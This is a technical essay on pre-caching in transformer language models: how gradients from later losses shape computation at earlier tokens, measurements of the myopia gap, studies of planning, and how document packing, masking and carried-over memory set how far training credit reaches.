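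Even when the difference between the two is small, the network may be giving up much of its present prediction to prepare for later ones. Suppose that the later target is 1.1*v* instead of 2*v*. Storing *u* now leads to a later loss of 1.21, while storing *v* still leads to a present loss of 1. Preparing therefore lowers the total loss by only 0.21, although the network gives up its entire present prediction to do so.

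With room for two numbers, the network stores both *u* and *v* and makes both predictions perfectly. The off-diagonal gradient still exists, because the later prediction still depends on what the network stored, but it no longer conflicts with the diagonal one. Capacity therefore determines how much preparing for the later prediction worsens the current one, but doesn't affect which losses can shape the computation.

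### Does the sacrifice survive unlimited capacity?

The same issue came up in the comments on janus's post, which claims that a language model "can and will implicitly sacrifice next-token prediction accuracy for long horizon prediction accuracy". (GPT-4 wrote most of the post's text under janus's direction, and janus endorsed it as technically correct.) David Scott Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would still do this and, if so, asked for a simple concrete example.

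Caspar Oesterheld replied that he didn't think janus was claiming that, and didn't think it was true either. In his view, the sacrifice comes entirely from limited capacity. Some intermediate computations serve both the next token and, say, the twentieth, and when they can't serve both fully, training has to compromise between them. He is right, and the table above is a small example. A network with unlimited capacity at every position would have even less need to prepare, since it could compute whatever it needed from the earlier tokens at the position where it needed it.

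Real networks are far from that limit, but they have more than one number to work with. The smallest version of GPT-2, which Wu and colleagues used in some of their experiments, keeps 768 numbers per token at each of its 12 layers. A transformer also does the same amount of processing at every token, even when the next one is easy to predict. After "The United States of", almost any network can predict "America" with only part of that processing. According to the post, networks probably spend most of their computation at such tokens preparing for harder predictions later, which would barely worsen the present one.

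Oesterheld also offered a toy model that separates the computation at a token from the prediction made there. The training data are triplets of an input *x* and two outputs, *z*1 and *z*2, and the model has three parts:

- *f* reads *x* and produces a summary, *y*.
- *g*1 predicts *z*1 from *y*.
- *g*2 predicts *z*2 from *y* and the true *z*1.

In a language model, *f* corresponds to the computation whose results later positions can read, *g*1 to the last step that turns those results into a prediction, and *g*2 to the computation at the next position. Training updates *f* to lower the losses on both *z*1 and *z*2, *g*1 to lower only the loss on *z*1, and *g*2 to lower the loss on *z*2.

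Because *f* has to support both outputs, it sometimes trades accuracy on one for accuracy on the other if it is small or its summary has to be short. But as with "a" and "an" in the fruit example, training doesn't push *g*1 toward values of *z*1 that make *z*2 easier to predict, because *g*2 receives the true *z*1.

In one of Oesterheld's examples, *z*1 is the *x*th Fibonacci number and *z*2 is the next one, so for *x* = 10 they are 55 and 89. Suppose that *g*1 is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and *g*2 is not. Then *g*1 could help *g*2 by outputting something like 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, hidden in the decimals, because 55 and 34 add up to 89. Training doesn't produce this either, because *g*2 never receives the output of *g*1 and the extra digits would slightly worsen the prediction of 55. Even if *g*2 did receive that output, the loss on *z*2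 plays no part in the updates to *g*1, so training would still remove the digits.

Look-ahead remains possible throughout. If computing *z*2 helps to predict *z*1, training will push *g*1 to compute it. For example, computing that the upcoming noun is "apple" helps to predict "an".

Oesterheld points out that *f* is a more delicate case than *g*1. Training does not push *f* to shape the prediction of *z*1 in ways that improve the prediction of *z*2, but only because *g*2 receives the true *z*1. If *g*2 received the model's own prediction and the gradient could pass through it, training would push *f* to make *g*1 output whatever helped predict *z*2. With teacher forcing, *f* can improve *g*2's prediction only through the summary.

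### Direct, pre-cached and shared gradients

Wu and colleagues sort the gradient by the position whose weights it changes. Rofin and colleagues start instead from one set of activations, at one position and one layer, and ask which parts of the gradient pass through it. They find the answer with a stop-gradient, an instruction to the training software that leaves the activations as they are but treats them as a constant during backpropagation. Comparing the gradients with and without the stop-gradient gives three parts:

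- The direct part runs from the position's own loss back through the chosen activations.
- The pre-cached part runs from later losses back through the same activations.
- The shared part is everything that reaches the weights without passing through those activations.

The three parts always add up to the full gradient, because the first two together are what the stop-gradient removes and the third is what it leaves.

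A network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic (again with invented numbers). The input is 1 at position 1 and 3 at position 2, so the activations are *w* and 3*w*. The first prediction is the first activation, and the correct answer is 2. The second prediction is the sum of the two activations, and the correct answer is 6. With *w* = 1, the network predicts 1 and 4, so the squared errors are 1 and 4.

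| Part of the gradient on *w* | Route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | First loss, through the first activation | −2 |
| Pre-cached | Second loss, through the first activation | −4 |
| Shared | Second loss, through the second activation | −12 |
| Total | | −18 |

All three values are negative, so each part pushes *w* up. The shared part accounts for two thirds of the push. Raising *w* also raises the first activation, so the shared part changes what the network computes at position 1, and one could easily conclude that it belongs to the first activation's episode.

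Changing the weights a computation uses isn't enough to make a loss part of that computation's episode, because the computation must also influence the loss. Suppose the same batch contains an unrelated document about tax law. The losses on that document also change *w*, and so change how the network handles position 1 in future. But overwriting the first activation would leave those losses exactly as they were. Losses at earlier positions in the same text also change *w*, and the activation can't influence them either. If changing shared weights were enough, every computation's episode would include the losses on the whole batch, even those at earlier positions in the same text.

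A later loss can send both kinds of gradient, as the second loss in the table does. That loss falls within the first activation's episode because of the −4, regardless of the −12.

Here, training adjusts the weights behind a computation in response to losses that the computation did nothing to cause. The March prediction was the reverse case, since it slightly influenced the June losses but received no credit from them. Neither case meets Carlsmith's condition of causal sensitivity.

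Weight sharing does matter for interpreting the features researchers find inside a network. Rofin and colleagues consider a feature that helps predict the next token at one position but not at another. The network learns the feature where it is useful and, because the weights are the same, computes it at both positions. For example, tracking whether a quotation is still open helps at the end of a sentence, where a closing quotation mark may follow. The network may also track this at "New" in "New York", where it doesn't help predict "York". A researcher who finds the feature at "New" can't conclude that training put it there to help later tokens. This is possible, and is called pre-caching, but the network may instead have learned the feature at positions where it helps predict the next token.

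### How far the span of a computation runs

To find an incentivized episode, we look for where the credit stops. Credit for a computation stops at the last position that can use its result, either directly or through other positions. If a window contains a single document and attention can reach all of it, that is the last position in the window. The span therefore depends on the token's position. In a window with 8,000 predictions, the computation at the first token can receive credit from all 8,000 losses, while the computation at the last token can receive it from only one. Document boundaries, packing and memory carried over between windows can move the end point.

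The top layer is an exception. Attention in each layer reads what the layer below computed at earlier positions, so later positions can't read the output of the top layer, which has no layer above it. That output therefore has a span of one token, the same as the prediction. In Oesterheld's terms, the lower layers are mostly *f*, and everything computed after the last activations that later positions can read is *g*1.

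The span can also include later losses that barely affect the computation at a token. If later positions put almost no attention weight on the token, the gradient that reaches it from their losses is close to zero, even though the connection exists.

Over this longer span, training shapes how the network allocates its computation. That can make a prediction less accurate while leaving it the best guess from the information the network has kept. In the example with one stored number, the network that keeps *v* has no information left about *u*, so it predicts zero for *u*, which is the best guess. Predicting 0.5 instead would raise the average error from 1 to 1.25 and would not improve the later prediction of 2*v*.

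The same can happen with words. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts where an article comes next and 0.3 in the other half. Telling the two kinds of context apart takes some computation. A network that uses that computation elsewhere would give "a" a probability of 0.6 in both. This raises the loss by about 0.2 nats per article, but training will still lead to it if the computation reduces the loss on later words by more than that. Lowering the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 because "an" leads to easier words would add another 0.02 nats and, as before, would not reduce the loss on later words.

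Barnes once assumed that everything at a position served only the prediction made there, but now guesses that preparing for later tokens may also indirectly affect the early predictions, though not by much. In the thread below the post, porby at first wrote that the network works out later text to help with the current prediction. Another commenter replied that total loss is sometimes lower when the network uses only part of its computation for the current token, and cited the first step of the induction head as an example. The commenter added that the network won't give a worse prediction than the information it has computed allows, but it doesn't use all its computation to find the best one. porby accepted the correction.

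## Measuring how much models prepare for later tokens

Gradients from later losses reach the computation at earlier tokens, but that doesn't show how much they make a model prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues published the first measurements. They trained pairs of networks, one normally and the other with myopic training, which blocks the gradient of each token's loss from reaching the computation at earlier tokens.

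Myopic training uses stop-gradients to keep the loss at each position from training the computation at earlier positions. When the network predicts "fish" in the textbook sentence, attention can still read what the network computed at "thanks", but the loss on "fish" trains only the computation at "the". Only the diagonal of the triangle of gradient terms remains. The computation at "thanks" can therefore help to predict "fish" only as a breadcrumb, meaning that features learned for predicting the word right after "thanks" are also useful later. If myopic training ends with a higher loss than ordinary training, the difference is an estimate of what the network gains from pre-caching.

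This measurement is only an estimate because myopic training may not find the best possible myopic network. Wu and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions, but one of them, that the loss has a single lowest point, doesn't hold for real networks.

### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

The myopia gap is the difference in total loss between the best myopic network and the best network overall. It measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss, and it depends on the architecture and the text.

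The local myopia bonus is the amount by which the predictions of a particular network, trained in the ordinary way, would improve if the computation at each token did nothing to prepare for later tokens while everything computed at earlier tokens stayed the same. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues froze an ordinary network and trained a second one whose attention read the frozen network's activations at earlier tokens. The second network can use the first one's preparation without having to do any itself, so the bonus measures how much accuracy the first one loses by preparing.

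The earlier example, in which a network predicts *u* now and a multiple of *v* later, shows how far apart the two can be:

| What the network has to do | Myopia gap | Local myopia bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 2*v* later, with room for one number | 3 | 1 |
| Predict 1.1*v* later, with room for one number | 0.21 | 1 |
| Predict 2*v* later, with room for two numbers | 0 by definition, up to 4 in practice | 0 |

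In the last row, a network that stores both numbers still predicts *u* as well as possible, so it counts as myopic and the gap is zero by definition. But myopic training does not reward storing *v* in the second slot, and without *v* the later error is 4. A gap measured by training can therefore be large even when preparing for later tokens does not worsen the present prediction.

### Tasks that require preparation

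Wu and colleagues first designed a task that a small network could hardly solve without pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number *x* and a signal that indicates which of two outputs is required. With probability *p*, the network must output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions. Otherwise, it must output the current *x*.

A two-layer network can solve this by computing sin(10*x*) at every position in the first layer and adding up ten of these values in the second. The sine of the current number never appears in the current answer, so computing it there is pure pre-caching. Without pre-caching, the network must compute ten sines from the raw numbers in its second layer, which is much harder.

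| Loss after | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by *p* to make the columns comparable. A network that always output zero would score 1.26, so myopic training achieved little or nothing. In the ordinary networks, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to read a quantity from the activations) recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer. It did so even at *p* = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. The network computes them all because there is no way to predict which ones will be needed.

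Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When one number had four digits and the other had eight, the ordinary network got 99% of the answers completely right and the myopic one got 26%. They then padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict and so leave the computation at those tokens free for other work. Padding to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary network's accuracy, but the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the myopic network having a longer input to search and never having learned to use the extra tokens for intermediate steps.

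### GPT-2 on ordinary text

These tasks show that pre-caching can be essential, but they were designed to require it. To study ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens each. As a baseline, they trained a version that predicted each token from only the token immediately before it.

| Training | Loss per token, in nats |
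|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading the frozen ordinary network | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the ordinary network typically gives the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one. Reading earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 nats with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic network gets about 94% of the benefit of context even though its training doesn't reward preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do with earlier text.

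The local myopia bonus is only 0.02 nats. We would need repeated runs to be confident of its exact size, but it suggests that the ordinary network prepares for later tokens mostly with spare capacity. The ordinary network did sacrifice some next-token prediction at the start of the sequence, where the myopic network predicted better. The myopic network soon fell behind as more earlier text became available, because its computation on that text had not prepared for later tokens.

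The experiment's 64-token sequences may be too short to show how much preparation helps. In the "Dr Okafor" example, the name returned after 400 tokens, and a definition at the start of a contract can matter thousands of tokens later. A model has more chances to use a stored result in longer sequences, so the gap could be larger there, but it could also be about the same if most useful preparation is for the next few words.

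A small gap also wouldn't make the incentivized episode shorter, because later losses would still send credit to earlier computation in ordinary training.

### Does the gap grow with scale?

Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. The gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They graph the losses without listing the values, and call pre-caching in the largest model "non-negligible".

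Unlike the GPT-2 networks, these models started from checkpoints produced by ordinary pretraining, because 10 million short sequences are too few to train the larger ones from scratch. This makes the gap harder to interpret. A model that had already learned to pre-cache may have kept some of that ability through myopic training, which would make the measured gap too small. Or myopic training may have damaged circuits the model relied on and ended before the model could develop replacements, which would make the gap too large. This damage could well be worse in larger models, whose circuits are more elaborate. The batch size also varied with model size, from 512 sequences per update for the smallest model to 64 for the largest, so the largest went through eight times as many updates.

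Informal experiments at the AI-safety company Conjecture avoided the problem of the starting point. Researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the settings for each architecture separately. The myopic models performed only slightly worse than the ordinary ones at 117 million parameters, and the gap grew with size. This agrees with the Pythia result, but the researchers had no figures to share. They described the work as preliminary and asked readers not to treat it as strong evidence.

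The two results make it likely that the gap grows with scale at these sizes, but they don't establish how fast it grows or whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a token would be for predicting the next one. If the gap keeps growing, developers would have to give up more and more performance to use myopic models.

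Wu and colleagues also compared the gradients at checkpoints throughout training of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The diagonal part was consistently larger than the off-diagonal part, and they infer that the immediate prediction dominates training. That may be right, but size at each step is a rough guide to the final effect, because small updates that keep pointing the same way can add up to more than large ones that point in different directions and cancel out.

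### Which gradients produce a feature

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole network. Rofin and colleagues study where particular features come from, using their division of the gradient into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. They train a network, fit a probe that reads a feature from its activations, and then repeat the training run with the same random choices. At every step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the network toward the final version of the feature. They add up these movements to get each part's influence.

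Researchers also remove parts of the gradient and see what the network fails to learn. Myopic training removes the part that trains the network to pre-cache, meaning to compute information at one position for use at later ones. To keep early and late positions from sharing weights, they use one set before a chosen position and another after it.

The first experiments used two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In the first task, the later tokens all repeat the most frequent of the random ones. A single layer of attention can compute this, and every version of the network reached an accuracy of 0.96 or higher on the first answer. In the second task, the later tokens repeat whichever token most often followed an "A", so the network first has to mark the positions that come after an "A". That mark doesn't help to predict the next random token. Networks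 with ordinary gradients reached an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00, with or without separate weights, while both kinds of myopic network reached only 0.76.

The influence measurements were less conclusive for the second task. The pre-cached gradient clearly produced the mark when the weights were separate, but no single part of the gradient stood out with ordinary shared weights. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the network with shared weights had learned a shortcut instead of the expected two-step circuit.

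#### The Othello board

OthelloGPT is a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the board internally, but that the representation is unreliable, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues divided the occupied squares into two groups. A square is useful for the next prediction if changing the color of its piece would change the set of legal next moves. For the other squares, the network could predict the next move perfectly without knowing the piece's color, though it may need the color later in the game.

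Probes read the useful squares more accurately at every layer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's influence. A positive value means the gradient pushed the network toward representing the squares.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
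| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence can't be distinguished from zero, but the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. This explains why the network represents these squares at all, and why it represents them less reliably than others. It is also good evidence of pre-caching, but shared weights seem to contribute more, so preparation accounts for only part of the board representation in the activations.

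The intervals come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth turn. In a separate comparison, a myopic OthelloGPT trained less stably, never matched the ordinary network's performance, and represented the board much worse.

#### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on 64-token pieces of simple children's stories, with ten random starts for each method. The loss was 2.53 ± 0.10 with ordinary training and 3.29 ± 0.02 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 nats is six times the gap for GPT-2, even though these models are much smaller.

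The two gaps aren't comparable because the data and the amount of training differ, and because the two groups block the gradient in different places. When attention reads an earlier token, it multiplies the activations there by two sets of weights to produce a key, which helps determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the information passed on. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before this multiplication, so later losses can still train the weights that read earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues block it afterwards, so later losses can't train those weights through the keys and values of earlier tokens. Their myopic networks therefore lose some training in how to use earlier text, as well as preparation for later tokens, and part of the 0.76 gap probably comes from that missing training.

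Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of network, and the direct gradient influenced these features far more than the pre-cached gradient did. In the two middle layers, however, the pre-cached gradient had more influence on a feature for how far into the original story a token came, which the network had to infer because each piece started at a random point. These results suggest that simple grammar, which is useful for the next word, needs no special preparation, and that preparation is for information such as position in the story, which can help with many later words.

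#### A large pretrained model

Repeating a full training run isn't practical for a model as large as Gemma 2 2B, Google's openly available model with about two billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time at a single token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then divided the total change in predictions for later tokens by the change in the prediction for the next token. This ratio is high for features that mainly affect later tokens.

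Across 14,565 features, the ratio ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. A feature for the article "An", which mostly affects the next word, had one of the lowest ratios, at 0.011. Features for class definitions in code, licensing terms and colons had some of the highest. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio was 1.63 ± 0.03 for these features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest.

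The ratio measures influence in the finished model, and Rofin and colleagues can connect it to credit only for training steps near the end. A feature may now mainly affect later tokens even though the network first learned it for another reason. The text samples also extended only ten tokens past the feature, so the method would miss anything stored for use hundreds of tokens later.

Researchers had already shown that simple probes can sometimes predict upcoming words from a model's activations, and pre-caching was one proposed explanation. To test it, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with high ratios. Most of the information that probes can recover about upcoming words therefore seems to come from features that also help predict the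 next token, as expected under the breadcrumbs explanation.

This doesn't show that pre-caching is rare, because much useful preparation doesn't help predict which words are coming. For example, the information stored at "Okafor" that the previous token was "Dr" is essential when "Dr" appears again, but it doesn't help a probe guess the next five words.

### How far ahead models plan

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a planning horizon, the number of tokens ahead for which a model has already computed something. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, they trained small GPT-style networks and compressed the networks' activations into short codes. They then measured how much the code for all the computation on a prompt revealed about the network's state just before it produced each later token.

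On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information was greatest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that by the tenth token after it. In a language with mostly local rules, computation that served only the next token would produce a similar pattern, so this result isn't evidence of look-ahead or pre-caching.

The second task was to find a path through a small graph. The prompt lists the connections in random order, and the answer runs from a fixed start to a fixed goal through two intermediate nodes, or four in a harder version. Here the information didn't fade steadily. In the easier version, the computation on the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network works backward from the goal.

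The network needs look-ahead to choose the first intermediate node correctly, because it has to know which branches lead to the goal. The information in the prompt's activations also suggests pre-caching. The answer always begins with the same start node, so working out the path while reading the prompt would barely help with the next prediction. But the prompt contains the connections themselves, so activations that merely recorded them would also reveal something about the answer. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, which allows a partial check. The prompt's activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the network didn't choose as about the decoy. In the harder version, where the network found a correct path only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The network therefore probably does some of the work in advance, though this method can't show whether pre-cached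 or shared gradients trained it to do so.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained networks to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Accuracy on the harder version rose to 85%, but the planning measures didn't differ consistently. On ordinary web text, they examined only which earlier computation was informative about the next token, and most of it was recent. This describes how models use earlier text, but doesn't show either kind of forward-looking computation.

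Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used a stricter test that intervenes on the model. It counts the model as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions:

1. A feature that promotes the later word is already active before the model writes the next one.
2. Suppressing that feature changes the next word and at least one of the words in between, and the later word no longer appears.

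They tried the test on a rhyming couplet. Anthropic researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger deployed model, represents candidate rhymes for this couplet before it begins the second line. The instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B also completed the couplet, ending on "habit", but nothing in the model passed the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so this case shows neither look-ahead nor pre-caching for the rhyme.

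Of 60 short programming tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one of the 13, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It had written "sorted(" and the name of the list, and was about to write a comma. A feature for "1", Python's index for the second element, was already active eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and sorted the list incorrectly.

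The model is looking ahead when it uses the later "1" to decide on the comma. The test requires a change in the next word, so it can't detect pure pre-caching, in which the model stores a feature only for later use. The 11 improvised tasks may therefore still have involved preparation.

The base model, which is the most relevant to pretraining, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The comparison puts the base model at a disadvantage because Nainani and colleagues chose tasks that the instruction-trained model could solve. They found that the base model often planned too, but sometimes for the wrong word. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the "2" of the correct formula and the minus sign of an incorrect one, and suppressing the features for the minus sign led it to write the correct formula. They conclude that instruction training improves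 the model's choice among plans but probably isn't the source of planning. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that base models already use an upcoming noun to choose between "a" and "an".

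## Finding where the span ends in documents, packed windows and carried-over memory

The attention mask sets which tokens each position can read, so it determines whether credit can cross between documents in the same window. Besides hiding later tokens, the mask can hide tokens from other documents, which is called document masking. With document masking, the span of a computation ends at the end of its document at the latest, but without it the span can run to the end of the window.

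### One window with three documents

Suppose a window of 8,192 tokens holds documents of 3,000, 1,000 and 4,192 tokens, in that order. Token 500 is in the first document. With document masking, the computation at token 500 can receive credit only from the 2,500 losses on tokens 501 to 3,000. With open attention, it can receive credit from the 7,692 losses on tokens 501 to 8,192. In both cases, the prediction at token 500 affects only the loss on token 501.

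| Token | Document | Later tokens in reach with document masking | Later tokens in reach with open attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | First | 2,500 | 7,692 |
| 3,500 | Second | 500 | 4,692 |
| 5,000 | Third | 3,192 | 3,192 |

Masking makes no difference to token 5,000 because nothing follows the third document. Across the whole window, masking removes about 59% of the possible links between a computation and a later position.

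Even with the mask, one prediction still crosses the document boundary. The last position in the first document can attend to token 500, and it predicts token 3,001, the first token of the second document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training setup that avoids this by leaving out the loss on the first token of every new document.

"Later" here refers to the order of the tokens in the window, which may differ from the order in which a person would read them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek taught its model to fill in missing text by cutting about a tenth of its training documents into three parts and moving the middle part to the end. In these documents, the computation at the closing words can receive credit from losses on the middle, but the computation in the middle gets none from losses on the closing words.

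### Documents longer than the window

A document of 20,000 tokens fills two windows of 8,192 tokens and leaves 3,616 for a third. Each window goes through the network separately, so attention at token 8,193 can't read token 8,000. If "Dr Okafor" first appears at token 8,000, the information stored there can help predict at most 192 later tokens, even though the document continues for another 12,000. No credit passes between windows, even if all three are in the same batch.

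In the Beam setup, the software cuts long documents at points that vary between passes through the data, then shuffles the pieces. If the cut fell after token 6,000 on another pass, a window of 8,192 tokens would run to token 14,192, and the computation at token 8,000 would have 6,192 later tokens in the same window. The span for the same token can therefore vary greatly in length between passes.

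*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on document boundaries in training data, reports that over 95% of pretraining tokens were in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer. It also examines a later training stage with windows of 65,536 tokens, longer than many books, where about two thirds of the tokens still came from the ordinary mix of short documents.

The 95% figure can't hold for every recent model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with windows that grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. DeepSeek introduced a new form of attention at the 64,000-token stage and used it for most of the training, which suggests that most of the roughly 32 trillion training tokens went through windows at least that long. A novel could fit in such a window, and the computation on its first page could receive credit from losses on its last.

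### Why an open path may carry little incentive

When attention can cross document boundaries, losses in the second document send gradients back to token 500. But those gradients add up to an incentive to prepare for the second document only if something in the first helps predict it.

Suppose 1% of all documents are about football and the developer shuffles the documents before packing them. The document after a football article still has a 1% chance of being about football, so storing the first article's subject wouldn't help the model predict the second document. Storing it may happen to help or hurt in any one window, and this affects the gradient, but these effects largely cancel out over many windows.

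Now suppose the developer packs related documents together, so that another football article follows 60% of the time. If the model has to predict whether the next document is about football, the note saves on average

0.6 ln(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.99) ≈ 2.1 nats

each time the first document is about football. (The numbers are invented.) The attention path is the same as before, but training now has a consistent reason to store the subject and carry it across the boundary.

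Gradients passed back from one document to an unrelated one can still consistently push the model to reduce interference between them. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) found that earlier documents distract the model. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 150 billion tokens, varying the packing and masking. The table gives average perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) on held-out documents, where lower is better.

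| Attention and packing | 2,048-token windows | 8,192-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Open, random documents | 9.17 | 9.07 |
| Open, documents from the same source | 8.83 | 8.85 |
| Open, similar documents | 8.55 | 8.29 |
| Document masking | 8.41 | 8.08 |

The effect was especially large for code. With the longer windows, document masking reduced perplexity on code from 7.50 to 5.01, a drop in loss of about 0.40 nats per token. The test presented each document on its own, as masking does in training, so part of the masked model's advantage may come from that match.

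*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) found a much smaller effect. Masking reduced perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53, or about 0.01 nats per token, in a model with 2,048-token windows. It also improved reading comprehension but made summarization slightly worse. The amount of interference from unrelated documents therefore seems to depend on the data and the model, but neither experiment suggests that reading them is useful.

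Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, tried to make earlier documents in a window useful for predicting later ones. They converted 235 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, found each document's closest neighbors, and chained the documents so that similar ones were mostly adjacent and each appeared only once. They then cut the chain into windows of 8,192 tokens and trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, changing nothing else about the training.

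In one example, a document says that the World Cup had never awarded more than $10 million before 2022. A later document in the same window says that FIFA set the prize money for 2022 at $42 million. A model that has kept the earlier fact can predict that the text will call that amount the highest so far.

Models trained this way averaged 43.2 on reading-comprehension tests, compared with 37.6 for models trained on randomly packed documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the score rose from 10.5 to 21.9. The new method did not help models answer factual questions from memory. Both kinds of model scored 17.0 on one test, and on another the new method scored 48.0 against 49.3 for random packing. When the models received relevant documents along with the questions, the new method did better on both tests. The gains therefore appeared where a model had to use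 text in its window, as we would expect if packing related documents together taught it to read across documents.

Shi and colleagues didn't measure where this skill came from. The losses in later documents could have trained the network to read earlier activations better, to store more useful information in them, or both. Only the second is pre-caching, and separating the two would require myopic training on the same related documents.

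*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) similarly reports that the effect of masking depends on how documents relate to each other. Masking worked best for ordinary data, but open attention gave a large benefit on collections of related news articles and on web pages kept in the order a crawler collected them. This benefit appeared only when the model passed through the data more than once. The developers also joined related synthetic texts into longer documents and left attention open within them. The training code therefore sets the boundary of the incentivized episode, which may not be where an author stopped writing.

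### Sliding-window attention

Some networks also limit attention by distance. With sliding-window attention, each position in a layer reads only a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Information can still travel further because each layer can carry it forward again. In a network with four layers that each look back 100 tokens, the input at token 500 can affect the first layer at token 600, the second at 700, the third at 800 and the fourth at 900.

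Activations that the first layer has already computed at token 500 have only three layers left to travel through, so they reach token 800. In general, the output of layer *k* in a network of *L* layers that each look back *w* tokens can reach

(*L* − *k*) × *w*

tokens further. For the top layer this is zero, as before. In the window with three documents, the span of every computation at token 500 would end well inside the first document, whether or not the developers used document masking.

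Credit may fade long before it reaches this limit. If each step along a route passes on 30% of the gradient, as in the earlier example with "thanks" and "fish", four steps pass on only 0.8% of it. But there may be many such routes, and their contributions add up.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the same rule when discussing how much text the software must reprocess to restore deleted activations. The smaller version of the model has 43 layers and a sliding window of 128 tokens, so sliding-window attention alone could carry information across about 5,504 tokens. The model's actual reach is longer because most layers can also read compressed entries, each covering a block of 4 or 128 earlier tokens. In the layers with blocks of 4, each position reads only the 512 entries the network selects as relevant. Unselected blocks can't influence that position or receive credit from it by this route, so the span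 depends partly on the text.

### Memory carried between windows

Some networks carry information across the window boundary. Transformer-XL (Dai et al., 2019) saves the activations from one window so that attention can read them in the next. Its training code applies a stop-gradient to the saved activations, the same operation as in myopic training but applied only between windows. If such a network processed the 20,000-token document in order, the note stored at token 8,000 could lower losses in the second window, but it would get credit only for losses up to token 8,192.

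Transformer-XL can still learn to use its memory well. Losses in the second window train the computation there to read the saved activations. Losses within each window also train the network to store information for later tokens, and the same weights store information near the end of the window. The saved activations can therefore be useful in the next window as a by-product, even though the losses there send no credit back to the computation that produced them.

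A recurrent network carries a state, a running summary of the text so far, from each token to the next. Developers can carry this state into the next window but cut the gradient at the boundary, as in Transformer-XL, or they can run backpropagation through several windows before updating the weights. If one update covers two windows of 8,192 tokens, gradients from 15,884 later tokens can reach the computation at token 500, compared with 7,692 when the gradient is cut. Given the same weights, both versions make the same predictions, so we can't tell from the network's behavior alone where the incentivized episode ends.

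The following table leaves aside effects that work by changing the weights.

| Act | Later loss | Influence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Any loss after its own | No | No |
| Computation | Same document and window, within reach of attention | Yes | Yes |
| Computation | Another document, document masking | No | No |
| Computation | Unrelated document, open attention | Yes | Yes, but mostly without a consistent direction |
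| Computation | Related document, open attention | Yes | Yes |
| Computation | Next part of the document, in a separate window | No | No |
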